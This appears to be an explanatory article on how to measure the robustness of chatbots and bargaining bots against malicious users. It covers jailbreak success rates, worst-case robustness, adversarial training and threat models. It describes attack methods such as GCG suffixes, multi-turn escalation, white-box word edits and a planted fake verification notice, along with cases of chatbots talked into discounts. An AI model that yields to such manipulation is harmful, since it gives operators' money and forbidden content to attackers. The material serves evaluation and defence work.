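# Measuring the robustness of dialogue systems to malicious users

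## Conversational systems, malicious users and how they are tested

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or by voice. Many do one job, such as booking a table, explaining a fare, helping someone repair a computer or haggling over a price. Engineers call these task-oriented or goal-oriented systems. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude take on almost anything a user types. Most new systems of either kind are built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. A firm that wants a sales bot can make one by giving a general model written instructions.

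The operator is the firm or person who provides the system to users, and its aims depend on what the system is for. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the broad aim of academic work on bargaining bots as helping people resolve conflicts or reach agreements. A shop has a narrower aim, which is to make the sale at the smallest discount the shopper will accept. Fortune (2024) reported that the startup Nibble had sold its haggling bot to more than 200 sellers of jewellery, furniture and car parts, on the theory that shoppers buy expensive things more readily when they have won even a small discount. The operator of a general chatbot wants it to help nearly everyone with nearly everything, but to refuse a fairly short list of requests, such as help with fraud or weapons.

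In research, the operator's goals can be reduced to a single score. Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems*, studied a bot that negotiates with a partner over how to divide three books, three hats and a ball. Each side has its own private values for the items, which add up to ten points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The more points the bot gets, the better it has done. In their sample conversation, both sides first claim the books and the hats. They then agree that the human gets all the books, worth six points to the human, and the bot gets the hats and the ball, worth seven points to the bot.

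### Users who work against the operator

A malicious user chooses what to say in order to get something the operator does not want to give. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* retells a case that the owner of a small British business described on Reddit in February 2026. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the firm's customer-service chatbot to create a discount and then to raise it, until the chatbot generated a coupon code for 80% off. The chatbot had no authority to give discounts and the ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and wrote the code in the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order.

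Other firms have had to answer for bad promises their chatbots made to customers who weren't attacking them. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a traveller whose grandmother had died relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement fare after the flight. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) reports that a chatbot at BMW Toronto offered a man $27,162.79 for his car because it had confused his loan balance with the dealership's price, an error of about $7,000. Both men asked ordinary questions, and a more accurate chatbot would have prevented both errors, but accuracy on ordinary questions does little to protect against a customer who will keep pushing for an hour.

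"Malicious" describes a user's aim in the conversation, not their character. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic let a modified version of its model Claude run a small shop in its office, where the customers were mostly staff having fun. Anthropic found that in the first trial, staff talked the shopkeeper into numerous discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. For the second trial, the company supplied newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, but no new defences against manipulation. The shopkeeper became much better at sourcing, pricing and selling to people who dealt with it in good faith, but it was still easy for others to manipulate. One employee, offering no evidence, convinced it that a whole part of the organisation had voted a certain way.

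This was an informal experiment, and nobody computed a rate of successful attacks. Unwise discounts became less of a problem in the second trial. Anthropic partly credits better instructions, but also mentions that colleagues had grown tired of pressing for deals and had moved on to other tricks. A shop's losses can therefore fall because the system is stronger or because attackers have lost interest, so its accounts alone are not a reliable measure of robustness. To tell these explanations apart, a tester has to supply the attackers.

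Malicious users of a general chatbot usually want information, such as how to build a phishing website, a fake page that collects other people's passwords. If the model refuses, an idle user may give up, but a malicious one tries a jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing or staging the request so that the model complies with what it should refuse. Models can also wrongly refuse harmless requests. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking how to stab a balloon to make it pop, taken from a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. Such collections matter when measuring attacks because a system that refused everything would resist every jailbreak but be useless.

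### Three things called robustness

In older work on dialogue systems, "robust" mostly meant tolerant of messy language. *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise* (Krone, Sengupta and Mansour, 2021) collects abbreviations, misspellings, paraphrases and similar features of live conversations with bots, and shows that these can make a system worse at recognising what the user wants.

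Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, had gone further and tested for two opposite faults. A system is over-sensitive if a harmless edit spoils its answer, and over-stable if an edit that reverses the meaning leaves its answer unchanged. Their main test bed was technical support for the Ubuntu operating system. They scored a model's replies by how well the technical verbs and nouns matched those in the real helper's reply, using F1, a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous words. On unedited questions, a model called VHRED scored 5.94 out of 100 for verbs. Swapping neighbouring words did no harm (6.10), but automatic paraphrasing lowered the score to 4.25. Then they negated the first verb of each utterance. The old answer no longer fitted the question, so the score should have fallen, but it was 6.06 because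 the model ignored the word "not".

In a second task, two bots, each with a private list, had to find the one entry that both lists contained by exchanging messages and openly selecting entries as guesses. They succeeded 94% of the time. When Niu and Bansal replaced every word of the messages with random words, the bots still succeeded 82% of the time. The bots succeeded 95% of the time when the replacement left out the names of entries, so they were using only the names in each other's messages.

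Niu and Bansal call some of these edits malicious, but nobody in their experiments stood to gain from them. They drew the edits from general patterns of error and rewording, without looking at the model's replies. Training on such edits helped. After training on paraphrases, VHRED scored 5.89 on paraphrased questions and 6.11 on normal ones. But there is little reason to expect the same training to stop a determined bargainer, since a sales bot that understands misspelled requests might still grant a ruinous discount.

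Robustness here means resistance to the user, or how well a system performs against the worst user in a stated set. The target system is the conversational system under test, including any filters around the model.

Newer systems also read web pages, emails and documents that neither the user nor the operator wrote, which exposes them to a separate problem called prompt injection. An outsider plants instructions in the text, and the model may follow them because it receives instructions and data in one stream and cannot reliably tell them apart. A job applicant might hide a line in white type in a CV, telling the recruiter's software to rate the candidate highly. The recruiter is then both the user and the victim. A malicious user can adapt each message to the system's last reply, whereas the outsider may never interact with the system. Many writers also use "prompt injection" or "direct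 prompt injection" for text that users type to override the operator's instructions, but that problem belongs with resistance to the user.

### Safeguards and testers

In refusal training, developers train the model further, on examples and human feedback, until it recognises and declines harmful requests. A system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, can add further rules. Filters sit outside the model. An input filter checks the user's message before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes filtering as the safeguard operators use most widely, but cites other researchers' observation that a jailbroken model can help the user evade an output filter by writing its answer in code. The paper therefore favours combining filters with defences inside the model.

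In red teaming, people attack a system to find its failures before real attackers do. They can work by hand or write programs that generate attacks automatically. A benchmark is a shared set of test items with fixed scoring rules, so that results from different laboratories can be compared. Mazeika and colleagues built the benchmark HarmBench because they found that earlier work on automated red teaming used at least nine different set-ups, with few methods in common. HarmBench tests whether models exhibit any of 510 harmful behaviours. They first compared 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, and found that no attack worked against all of them and no defence stopped every attack.

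### One test from start to finish

A typical jailbreak test begins with a list of goals, written as plain requests like the one for a phishing website. The tester has to decide whose rules determine which requests are forbidden. Mazeika and colleagues used the usage policies of four AI companies, but requests based on a policy do not necessarily break it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ten "political activities" requests in a set of 160 from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. They judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Another supposedly harmful request in the set was for tips on using adult dating apps.

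Next the tester applies an attack to each goal, for example by appending a string of characters to the request or by putting it into another encoding. A person may write the attack, or a program may search for it by trying candidates on the target system or only on another model. The tester also decides how long the conversation runs and how many tries each goal gets. The number of tries ranges from one to several hundred across studies that report their results under the same name. Beyer and colleagues point out that commonly used sets of requests consist mostly of single messages in English. A test built on those would never have reproduced the British customer's hour of persuasion.

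The way testers collect a system's replies can considerably change the measured success rate of an attack. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack, GCG, which searches for a string to append, against a small Llama model from Meta, and varied only details that a careful researcher might settle either way. The attack succeeded on 77% of goals with Meta's own template for marking up the conversation, 85% with the default template of a popular software library, 71% with the model's numbers stored at lower precision, and 47% with no system message. Mazeika and colleagues found that the point at which the tester cuts off the reply could also shift the success rate by up to 30% when a simple search for set phrases decided what counted as success.

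A person, a rule that looks for phrases of refusal, or another language model must then judge each reply. Model judges are cheap, but in the tests reported in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), they performed on average only slightly better than chance. Evaluators must also decide what the judge should look for. The British customer obtained a coupon code but not the goods at a fifth of their price. Someone who read only the conversation would record a successful attack, even though the firm's accounts would show that it had failed.

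The last step is to report a rate. In a slightly simplified version of the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, for a test with one attempt per goal,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i\big)$$

Here $P_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ plain requests, and $\tau$ is the attack that rewrites it. The target system $L$ replies to the rewritten request. The judge $J$ compares the reply with the original request and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If 40 of 100 goals get a 1, the rate is 40%. Despite its name, the rate usually measures the share of goals that the attacker achieved, which can differ greatly from the share of attacks that worked when there are several attempts per goal.

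Testers must also decide whether to report the uncertainty in their results, and few report it. Beyer and colleagues give an example with 150 requests, a fairly typical number, of which 75 succeed. The measured success rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%, so another system with a rate of 45% on a test of the same size might be no safer.

The same steps apply to a bargaining bot, with some changes. The attacker wants a lopsided deal, the attack is a whole conversation, and the points each side earns replace the judge's verdict. Cheng and colleagues could therefore report an average number of points, whereas a jailbreak study reports the share of attacks that succeed. Using points avoids disputes over what counts as a harmful reply, but an operator still has to decide how many lost points are acceptable.

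## Robustness defined as performance against the worst possible user

A bargaining bot's score depends on whom it bargains with. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a review of research on software negotiators, lists average utility, the mean value of the deals an agent obtains, as by far the most common measure of success. The review treats robustness separately, as how well the agent resists exploitation by an opponent who switches tactics. A highly specialised agent can score very well on average even if someone who knows its strategy can easily exploit it.

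Cheng and colleagues define robustness by the worst user instead. In symbols,

$$R(A)=\min_{u\in U}\ \mathbb{E}\,[S(A,u)]$$

Here $A$ is the target system and $U$ is the set of users the tester considers feasible. Each $u$ in that set is a complete way of behaving, including what to say after every possible reply. $S(A,u)$ is the system's score from one conversation with that user, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, such as the items on offer and randomness in the system's choice of words. Robustness is thus the system's average score over many conversations with the user who lowers that average most, so a robust system can still score badly in a single unlucky conversation.

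An ordinary test measures something else:

$$\bar S(A)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim D}\ \mathbb{E}\,[S(A,u)]$$

where $D$ describes how often each kind of user turns up among normal customers. Suppose a bot gets 7 points from 99 customers in every 100, and nothing from the hundredth, who has hit on a phrase that makes it give everything away. Its average is 6.93 and its robustness is 0.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, report average and worst-case success rates for systems that try to persuade people to give to charity, each tested on three simulated users. Their own system succeeded in 79.5% of conversations on average and in 73.7% with the most difficult user. The two figures are close, but the lowest result among three simulated users is weak evidence of how the system would perform with a different one. None of the three was trying to get anything out of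 the system.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

In some small games, researchers can find the worst opponent exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures the "exploitability" of game-playing programs, which is how much a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply to the other side's strategy, averaged over the players. The games are finite and small enough for linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find that best reply.

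Open conversation is far too large for this. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words there are $10^{30}$ possible ten-word messages, and a user can send several, choosing each one in the light of the last reply. A tester has to build some particular attacker $u'$ and see how the system does. Because the minimum over a set cannot be higher than the value for any one member,

$$R(A)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,[S(A,u')]\quad\text{for every } u'\in U.$$

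If a bot averages 3 points against an attacker, its robustness is at most 3, and it may be 1 if a stronger attacker exists. If the attack fails and the bot averages 6 points, its robustness is at most 6, which is not much use to the operator. Testing more attackers can lower this bound but never raise it. Two such bounds also can't show which of two systems is more robust, because the system with the higher bound may have had less inventive testers.

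Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made this argument about image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with changes too slight for a person to notice. The error rate on ordinary test images is an unbiased estimate of the error rate on new ones, but the error rate under a particular attack is a biased estimate of the worst case, because it can be too low but never too high. They call the gap the model's "obscurity" to that attack, meaning that harmful inputs exist but the attack does not find them.

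The shortfall could be large enough to reverse the ranking of two defences. On one set of images, a defence called PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation, while a model trained on attacked images kept 47%. When Uesato and colleagues used stronger attacks, PixelDefend's accuracy dropped below 10%, but they found no comparable drop for the model trained on attacked images.

Guaranteeing that no user can push the score below some level requires an argument that covers every possible user. Nobody has such an argument for a large language model in free conversation, but ordinary software around the model can sometimes provide the guarantee. For example, a checkout that rejects any discount above 10% caps the loss on each order, whatever the chatbot has promised.

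### The bargaining game and the attackers

Cheng and colleagues took their game of dividing books, hats and balls from *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), in which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues built bots to play it. Each game has between five and seven items. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so the players cannot both get the full ten points. The players talk until one declares a deal, and then each separately enters who gets what. Both score zero if the entries conflict or if either player walks away, which the rules allow after ten turns.

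Cheng and colleagues tested two of these bots. The supervised agent learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. The reinforcement-learned agent started the same way, then practised against a fixed copy of the supervised agent and was adjusted to favour whatever had raised its score. Both are tiny compared with current language models, and we can learn little about modern chatbots from their weaknesses. They are useful because the scoring is exact and the attackers had very different powers.

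The attackers' reward was their lead over the target, that is, their own score minus the target's:

$$r_{\text{adv}} = S_{\text{adv}} - S_{\text{target}}$$

The attacker's lead runs from −10 to 10. Two of the attackers were black-box, meaning they could talk to the target and see what it finally entered but could not look inside it. One was a bot trained by reinforcement learning, over many conversations, to increase its lead. The other, the transfer attack, bargained normally for three turns and then reused a closing sentence that had worked well in a different conversation.

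The remaining attackers were white-box, meaning they had full access to the target's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). In the reactive attack, a program changed two words of an ordinary message so that the target would end the bargaining at once and enter a bad split. The preemptive attack aimed to make the target lower its demands in its next reply, after which the attacker ended the bargaining. At each turn, the strongest attackers tried the reactive attack, then the preemptive one. If neither looked promising, they either sent an ordinary message and waited for a better moment or used a transferred sentence.

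In one published conversation, the target asked for the balls and the book, and the attacker answered with a slightly garbled demand for the same things. The target then ended the conversation and entered a split that gave the attacker all five items, worth ten points to the attacker, although the target had not agreed to this in any ordinary sense.

### What the average test missed

Each figure below is the opponent's average lead across 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, with the target's score in brackets. The ordinary opponent is the agent trained by reinforcement learning, playing normally. The last column is for a third agent, which Cheng and colleagues trained to withstand attack.

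| Opponent | Supervised agent | Reinforcement-learned agent | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 2.68 (4.55) | 0.05 (5.00) | −0.13 (6.64) |
| Transfer attack | −0.13 (6.54) | −1.19 (6.84) | −2.66 (7.59) |
| Learned black-box attacker | 4.25 (4.03) | 2.32 (4.79) | −1.80 (7.51) |
| Preemptive attack | 2.81 (4.95) | 0.77 (6.01) | −1.77 (7.41) |
| Reactive attack | 5.40 (3.43) | 4.95 (3.77) | 4.52 (4.31) |
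| Combined, otherwise wait | 5.83 (2.96) | 5.78 (2.95) | 3.98 (4.07) |
| Combined, otherwise transfer | 5.62 (3.05) | 5.70 (2.92) | 3.93 (4.13) |

On the ordinary test, the reinforcement-learned agent looks like a much better bargainer than the supervised agent. It nearly ties with the opponent that beats the supervised agent by 2.68 points. Under the strongest attack, the two agents lose by 5.78 and 5.83 points, so the gap between them shrinks from 2.63 points to 0.05. The lowest average score that any attacker inflicted was 2.96 for the supervised agent and 2.92 for the reinforcement-learned agent. These two scores are indistinguishable, because a score between 0 and 10, averaged over 2,000 conversations, has a 95% margin of error of up to about 0.2 points. Training against an imitation of a human bargainer taught the reinforcement-learned agent to bargain better with that sort of partner,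 but gave it almost no protection against a partner who could read its weights.

The reinforcement-learned agent lost by 5.78 points to a better attacker, but the transfer attacker finished 1.19 points behind it. A tester who had tried only the transfer attack might have wrongly reported that the agent profits from being attacked. Uesato and colleagues had warned about this kind of attack, because its success depends on how closely the case it was prepared on resembles the case it is used on. Here the items, their values and the earlier conversation all differed between the two cases.

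Part of that flattering result also comes from a rule in the experiment. At the end of each conversation the attacker accepted whatever split the target had entered, so every conversation under attack ended in a deal. Ordinary conversations had no such rule, and 24% of the reinforcement-learned agent's conversations with its normal opponent ended with no deal and no points. Its average of 5.00 works out at about 6.5 points per deal. Measured against 6.5 instead of 5.00, the 6.84 it scored under the transfer attack is hardly an improvement, and the fall to 2.95 under the combined attack is steeper.

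In their abstract, Cheng and colleagues write that their attacks moved the reinforcement-learned agent's advantage from 2.68 to −5.76. The 2.68 is the agent's lead over the weaker, supervised agent, while the −5.76 is its result against the attacker. Against an opponent of its own standard, the agent started at −0.05, so the attack lowered its advantage by about 5.7 points rather than 8.4.

Which attacker counts as the worst can also depend on the statistic used. The reactive attacker outscored the reinforcement-learned agent in 90% of conversations and the combined attacker did so in 87%, but the combined attacker won by a larger margin on average.

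### Training the agent against an attacker

If robustness is a minimum over users, the obvious way to improve it is to find the worst user and train against that user. Adversarial training does this repeatedly. Cheng and colleagues first adjusted the target to do better against the learned black-box attacker, then let the attacker adjust to the new target, and went on alternating until neither changed much. Formally they were looking for

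$$\min_{A}\ \max_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\,[S_{\text{adv}}-S_{\text{target}}],$$

the target that leaves the best attacker with the smallest lead.

The training worked well against the attacker it used, whose lead of 2.32 became a deficit of 1.80. That attacker still came out ahead in 63% of conversations, so it must have lost heavily in the rest. The preemptive attack, which the agent had not trained on, also went from a small lead to a deficit. The reactive attack barely weakened, from 4.95 to 4.52, and became the strongest of the set.

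Cheng and colleagues report an average gain of 1.5 points across all their attacks. But they define robustness by the worst attack, and by that measure the gain is 1.26 points, as the largest lead any attack achieved fell from 5.78 to 4.52. This is still a real improvement, and the agent also did better in ordinary play. Its score against the normal opponent rose from 5.00 to 6.64, largely because it closed a deal in 92% of conversations instead of 76%.

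The paper does not report training a new attacker from scratch against the finished agent. The white-box attackers partly make up for this, because they compute their messages from the target's weights, and they are the ones that kept winning. The −1.80 shows that the agent can handle the attacker it was trained with, but it is weak evidence about black-box attackers in general, because a newly trained one might well find a different weakness.

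In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put a superhuman Go program through nine rounds of adversarial training. The final version usually beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. They then trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. The new attacker won 81% of its games, even though the program was searching deeply enough to play well above human level. A held-out attack, meaning one the defender has not trained on, is therefore a much more demanding test of adversarial training than an attack from an earlier round. Go should also be easier to defend than conversation, since the rules allow few moves at each turn and the program was already far better than any human.

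### Is the worst user the right user to measure?

The argument for judging dialogue systems by how they perform against the worst possible user rests on four premises. First, malicious users search for weaknesses, so the rarity of a weakness in normal traffic offers little protection. Second, a tester can specify which users are feasible. Third, whatever the attacker gains, the operator loses. Fourth, the operator should prefer the system that performs better in its worst case. The first premise is the best supported, and the others all need qualifying.

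#### Attackers search

*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) had large language models bargain over 100 points. Each side had a private cost of 30, so a deal left a surplus of 40 to share. If they failed to agree, both sides got zero. The attacker was always GPT-5.2. A program repeatedly rewrote the attacker's instructions and kept the most profitable versions. Profit was the only criterion, so no judge had to decide what counted as an attack.

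Before this search, the six target models looked interchangeable, with the attacker taking an average surplus of between 20.25 and 22 from each, close to an even split. After the search it took between 39.10 and 65, so the differences between models appeared only under attack. In the 2019 study, by contrast, two agents differed in an average test, but the difference nearly vanished under attack.

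The search can be short. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to play a coin-splitting game against a much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. In each round, the players' private hands of rock, paper or scissors determined which of them valued the coins more. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one, sometimes just by misstating which hand beats which.

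Still, the premise is about malicious users, and an operator serves everybody. If a fraction $p$ of users attack as well as anyone can and the rest behave normally, the expected score is

$$(1-p)\,\bar S(A)+p\,R(A).$$

If we take the table's own-score figures at face value and use the lowest score under attack as $R(A)$, the reinforcement-learned agent is the better choice until more than about 90% of users are attackers, even though its minimum is slightly lower. Looking only at $R(A)$ amounts to setting $p=1$. That is reasonable where one successful attack would be catastrophic, the case Uesato and colleagues had in mind, or where one customer's trick would spread online within hours, but it is a poor guide for a shop that loses a few pounds to an occasional haggler.

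#### The tester can say which users are feasible

Unless $U$ is restricted, the definition cannot be used to distinguish good bots from bad ones. Under the original rules of the bargaining game, a user who rejects every offer leaves both sides with zero, the lowest possible score. If $U$ includes such a user, every bot has a robustness of zero.

Researchers therefore exclude users who refuse everything. Liu and colleagues trained their difficult simulated user partly on whether its replies were reasonable, because they considered someone who always rejects everything unrealistic. Cheng and colleagues prevented refusal by requiring the attacker to accept the target's final split. Where testers allow near-refusal, it tends to produce the lowest score. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.695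 from a seller who begged, 0.499 from one who hurled insults, and 0.117 from one who turned down nearly every offer. That last figure is the buyer's worst-case score, but a seller who rejects nearly every offer has not necessarily exploited a weakness in the buyer.

A tester can also make $U$ too broad, for example by including white-box attackers, who can read the system's weights, when testing a shop's chatbot whose customers cannot. The largest lead over the reinforcement-learned agent is 2.32 if $U$ includes only black-box attackers and 5.78 if it also includes white-box attackers. Enlarging $U$ can lower a system's robustness but never raise it, so a robustness figure can be interpreted only if the tester states which users it covers.

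#### What the attacker gains, the operator loses

In Go this holds by definition, because one side's win is the other's loss. In bargaining it does not. The players value things differently, so a good deal can suit both, and a failed one hurts both. A selfish user wants the highest score for themselves and may not care what the system gets. To measure what such a user does, one would first find

$$u^{*}\in\arg\max_{u\in U}\ \mathbb{E}\,[S_{\text{user}}(A,u)]$$

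and then report the system's expected score against $u^{*}$. That score can be no lower than $R(A)$, and it may be a good deal higher.

The attackers in the 2019 study were rewarded for their lead over the target, so they would give up one point of their own to make the target lose two, which a real customer wouldn't do. Wang and colleagues' attacker maximised only its own profit, and their results show that ranking targets by the attacker's profit can give a different order from ranking them by their own results. GPT-5.2 was the most resistant of the six targets by the attacker's profit, giving away 39.10 against Kimi-K2's 42.40, but its own result was much worse, at −13.10 against −2.40. The totals imply that GPT-5.2 made a deal in only 13 of 20 conversations but lost about 20 points in each deal. Kimi-K2 always made a deal and usually lost a little.

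Selfish attackers may be harmless. Piche and colleagues also trained an agent that cooperates with cooperative partners and retaliates against greedy ones. When they trained a selfish newcomer against it, the newcomer learned that cooperating earned it the most points. A spiteful user, willing to lose points to make the agent lose some, could still have lowered the agent's score. They tested their agent on greedy and learning opponents and offered no worst-case guarantee, which they call "not straightforward to define" in games where the two sides' interests partly overlap. It is safer to assume that the attacker's gain is the system's loss in a jailbreak, because the operator generally loses when the user gets the forbidden answer.

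#### A higher minimum makes a better system

An agent that never agrees to anything scores zero with every user, and no attacker ever takes a lead over it. Judged by the attacker's largest lead, it is far more robust than either of the bots that lost by nearly six points. In Wang and colleagues' game, it would also have outscored all six language models, whose average scores under attack ranged from −2.40 down to −25. When Wang and colleagues gave the models short written rules drawn from the models' own worst conversations, their scores against the same attacker rose to between 1.55 and 9.30. These are large improvements, but an even split would have given each model 20, and the lowest score is barely above the zero earned by refusing every deal.

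The forced-agreement rule in the 2019 study prevents this kind of empty success, but it rewards a bot that ignores the conversation and always claims every item. Because the attacker accepts whatever the target enters, such a bot would score a perfect 10 against every attacker in the table. With real people it would score close to zero, since they would enter something else or leave.

When Lewis and colleagues' bots bargained with humans, people walked away more often from the agent trained with reinforcement learning, which bargained harder than the supervised agent, even though leaving earned them nothing. The reinforcement-learned agent lost by 0.7 points on average and the supervised agent by 1.1, so reinforcement learning helped if only the score difference counts. But the reinforcement-learned agent's own score was lower, at 4.3 compared with 4.7. The most aggressive version outscored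 its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2, but it reached a deal in only 57% of conversations and also scored slightly less than the supervised agent, which only imitated people.

The remedy is to report the minimum score alongside the ordinary score, or to compare minimums only among systems whose ordinary score is high enough. An agent that never agrees fails because its ordinary score is too low, as does a chatbot that refuses every request, harmful or not. Cheng and colleagues' adversarially trained agent passes because it did better than its predecessor both in ordinary play and against every attacker they tried.

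## Specifying the attacker: goal, access, knowledge and effort

Cygnet, a Llama model with added defences, resisted every automated attack in its developers' tests except one that edited the model's internals. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced people chatted with Cygnet and got harmful answers to 70.4% of requests from the set used in those tests. The main difference was who attacked, but the system prompts may also have differed, so the gap does not exactly measure the effect of changing the attacker. Neither result means much without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they can see and know, and how much effort they can make.

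### A formal threat model

Chouldechova and colleagues define a probabilistic threat model for jailbreaking as

$$\mathcal{M}=(s,\mathcal{D},\mathcal{C}).$$

The success criterion $s$ takes a reply and the plain request behind it, and returns 1 if the reply is one the operator actually wanted to prevent. It is called an "oracle" because testers can seldom consult it and must use a judge instead. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes how often attackers pursue each goal, and the tester's list of requests should be a sample from it. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover the attacker's information, resources and constraints.

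For an attacker $u$, the attack success probability is then

$$\alpha(u)=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[s(Y_u;P)=1\big],$$

where $Y_u$ is what the system produces when $u$ pursues goal $P$. A measured attack success rate is an estimate of this probability. The conditions also settle which users are feasible, so they supply the set $U$ in the definition of robustness. If a system scores 1 for each goal it denies the attacker and 0 for each goal it gives up,

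$$R(A)=1-\max_{u\in U(\mathcal{C})}\alpha(u).$$

Changing $s$, $\mathcal{D}$ or $\mathcal{C}$ changes the quantity being measured, even if the system stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues liken some published comparisons to comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. Comparing a model's success rates for different kinds of harm has a similar problem, because the adult-content requests, for example, may be easier than the hate-speech requests. The comparison makes sense if both sets of requests reflect what people actually ask.

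### A bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank's chatbot can answer questions about a customer's account and transfer up to £1,000 to payees on an approved list. Its security team might write down two attackers:

| | Opportunist | Prepared fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Money reaches a payee who is not on the list | The same |
| Goals | Transfers of the sizes seen in past fraud | The same |
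| Access | Replies in the chat window | The same, plus a copy of the openly available model underneath |
| Knowledge | Nothing about the instructions or filters | The full instructions and the design of the filters |
| Conversation | Up to 20 messages | No limit |
| Who attacks | A customer typing by hand | A capable model directed by an experienced fraudster |
| Budget | One account, which the bank closes if it notices | 50 accounts and several weeks |

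The table covers only theft. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025), whose threat model includes banking chatbots, also lists attacks that disrupt the service and attacks that extract private information. Adding such goals can greatly change the attack success rate. For example, if the chatbot allows 1% of attempts to move money and 40% of attempts to learn someone else's balance, the rate is 1% on theft alone and 20.5% on an equal mix of the two.

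Measured robustness also depends on what counts as a successful attack. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest in which people tried to get money out of a simulated bank, for prizes totalling $6,500. Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attacks against 14 models under several payment policies. Under a policy with one approved recipient, the models requested a transfer in 79.4% of runs, but money went to a forbidden recipient in 25 of 34,972 runs, or 0.07%. Most of the requested transfers went to the approved recipient, as the instructions allowed, so counting every request as a successful attack would have greatly overstated the attackers' success.

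### What the attacker can see and know

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. White-box attackers have the model's weights, so they can also observe its internal states and compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output. A black-box attacker with output scores sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Two failed attempts can receive identical refusals even if the model was more likely to comply with one of them, and a program can use the scores to tell which came closer. The most restricted attacker sees only the replies.

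A white-box attacker can ignore the model's weights, so the best white-box attacker is at least as strong as the best attacker who sees only the model's replies. But a particular white-box attack can be weak. Against a defence called LAT, Li and colleagues found that GCG, which uses gradients, achieved 2.9% of goals, while PAIR, in which a language model rewrites requests after reading the target's replies, achieved 5.8%. Nasr and colleagues also consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable.

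The choice of interface can change the measured success rate. Cygnet's chat page ended the conversation when the model detected harmful content, but its programming interface let the user continue. Counting successes after that point raised the human success rate from 70.4% to 77.5%.

Knowledge of the defence is separate from access to the model. An attacker may have the bank's full instructions without the weights, or may not know that any filter exists. Participants in a contest run by Nasr and colleagues saw false names for the models and did not know whether a defence was in place. Knowing which defence they faced could have saved them time on attacks that were unlikely to work. One of Li and colleagues' testers had relied heavily on a particular trick against Cygnet but found LAT almost immune to it.

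### One message or a long conversation

Most studies find that attackers succeed more often when they can send several messages. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 35% of the time with a single message and 86% of the time with five turns. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares attacks built from the same harmful intentions and also finds that success rises with the number of turns.

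It is less clear why a conversation helps the attacker. It provides feedback and further chances, and it also fills the model's context with material that may make a refusal less likely. *M2S* (2025) reports that multi-turn jailbreaks condensed into a single message often worked as well as the originals or better. For those attacks, the conversation helped the attacker find the right words but was not needed to deliver them. A limit of one message per session would therefore give the bank little protection against an attacker who had found the wording elsewhere.

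Uchibeke found a case where the earlier messages were essential. He replayed each attack twice, once as the attacker's final message alone and once as the full sequence. For one family of attacks, forbidden payments rose from 1 in 2,184 runs with the final message alone to 112 in 2,183 with the full sequence. Almost all of these came from attackers who had planted a fake notice that the bank's verification tool had approved the recipient. Across all other attacks, forbidden payments rose from 9 in about 37,000 runs to 18 in about 35,000. The replayed attackers could not respond to what each new model wrote, so the experiment probably understates how much a live conversation helps an attacker.

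The number of turns is only one of several limits on an attacker's effort. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 goals, first with up to 50 interactions per goal, and then with up to 10, few retries and no fresh starts. Against GPT-5, the success rate of an attack called Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, while that of Crescendo, which escalates gradually from innocent questions, stayed at about 24%. Chain of Attack ranked first of the five only with the larger budget. Each attack used its own judge, and stricter judging lowers most of these figures a good deal.

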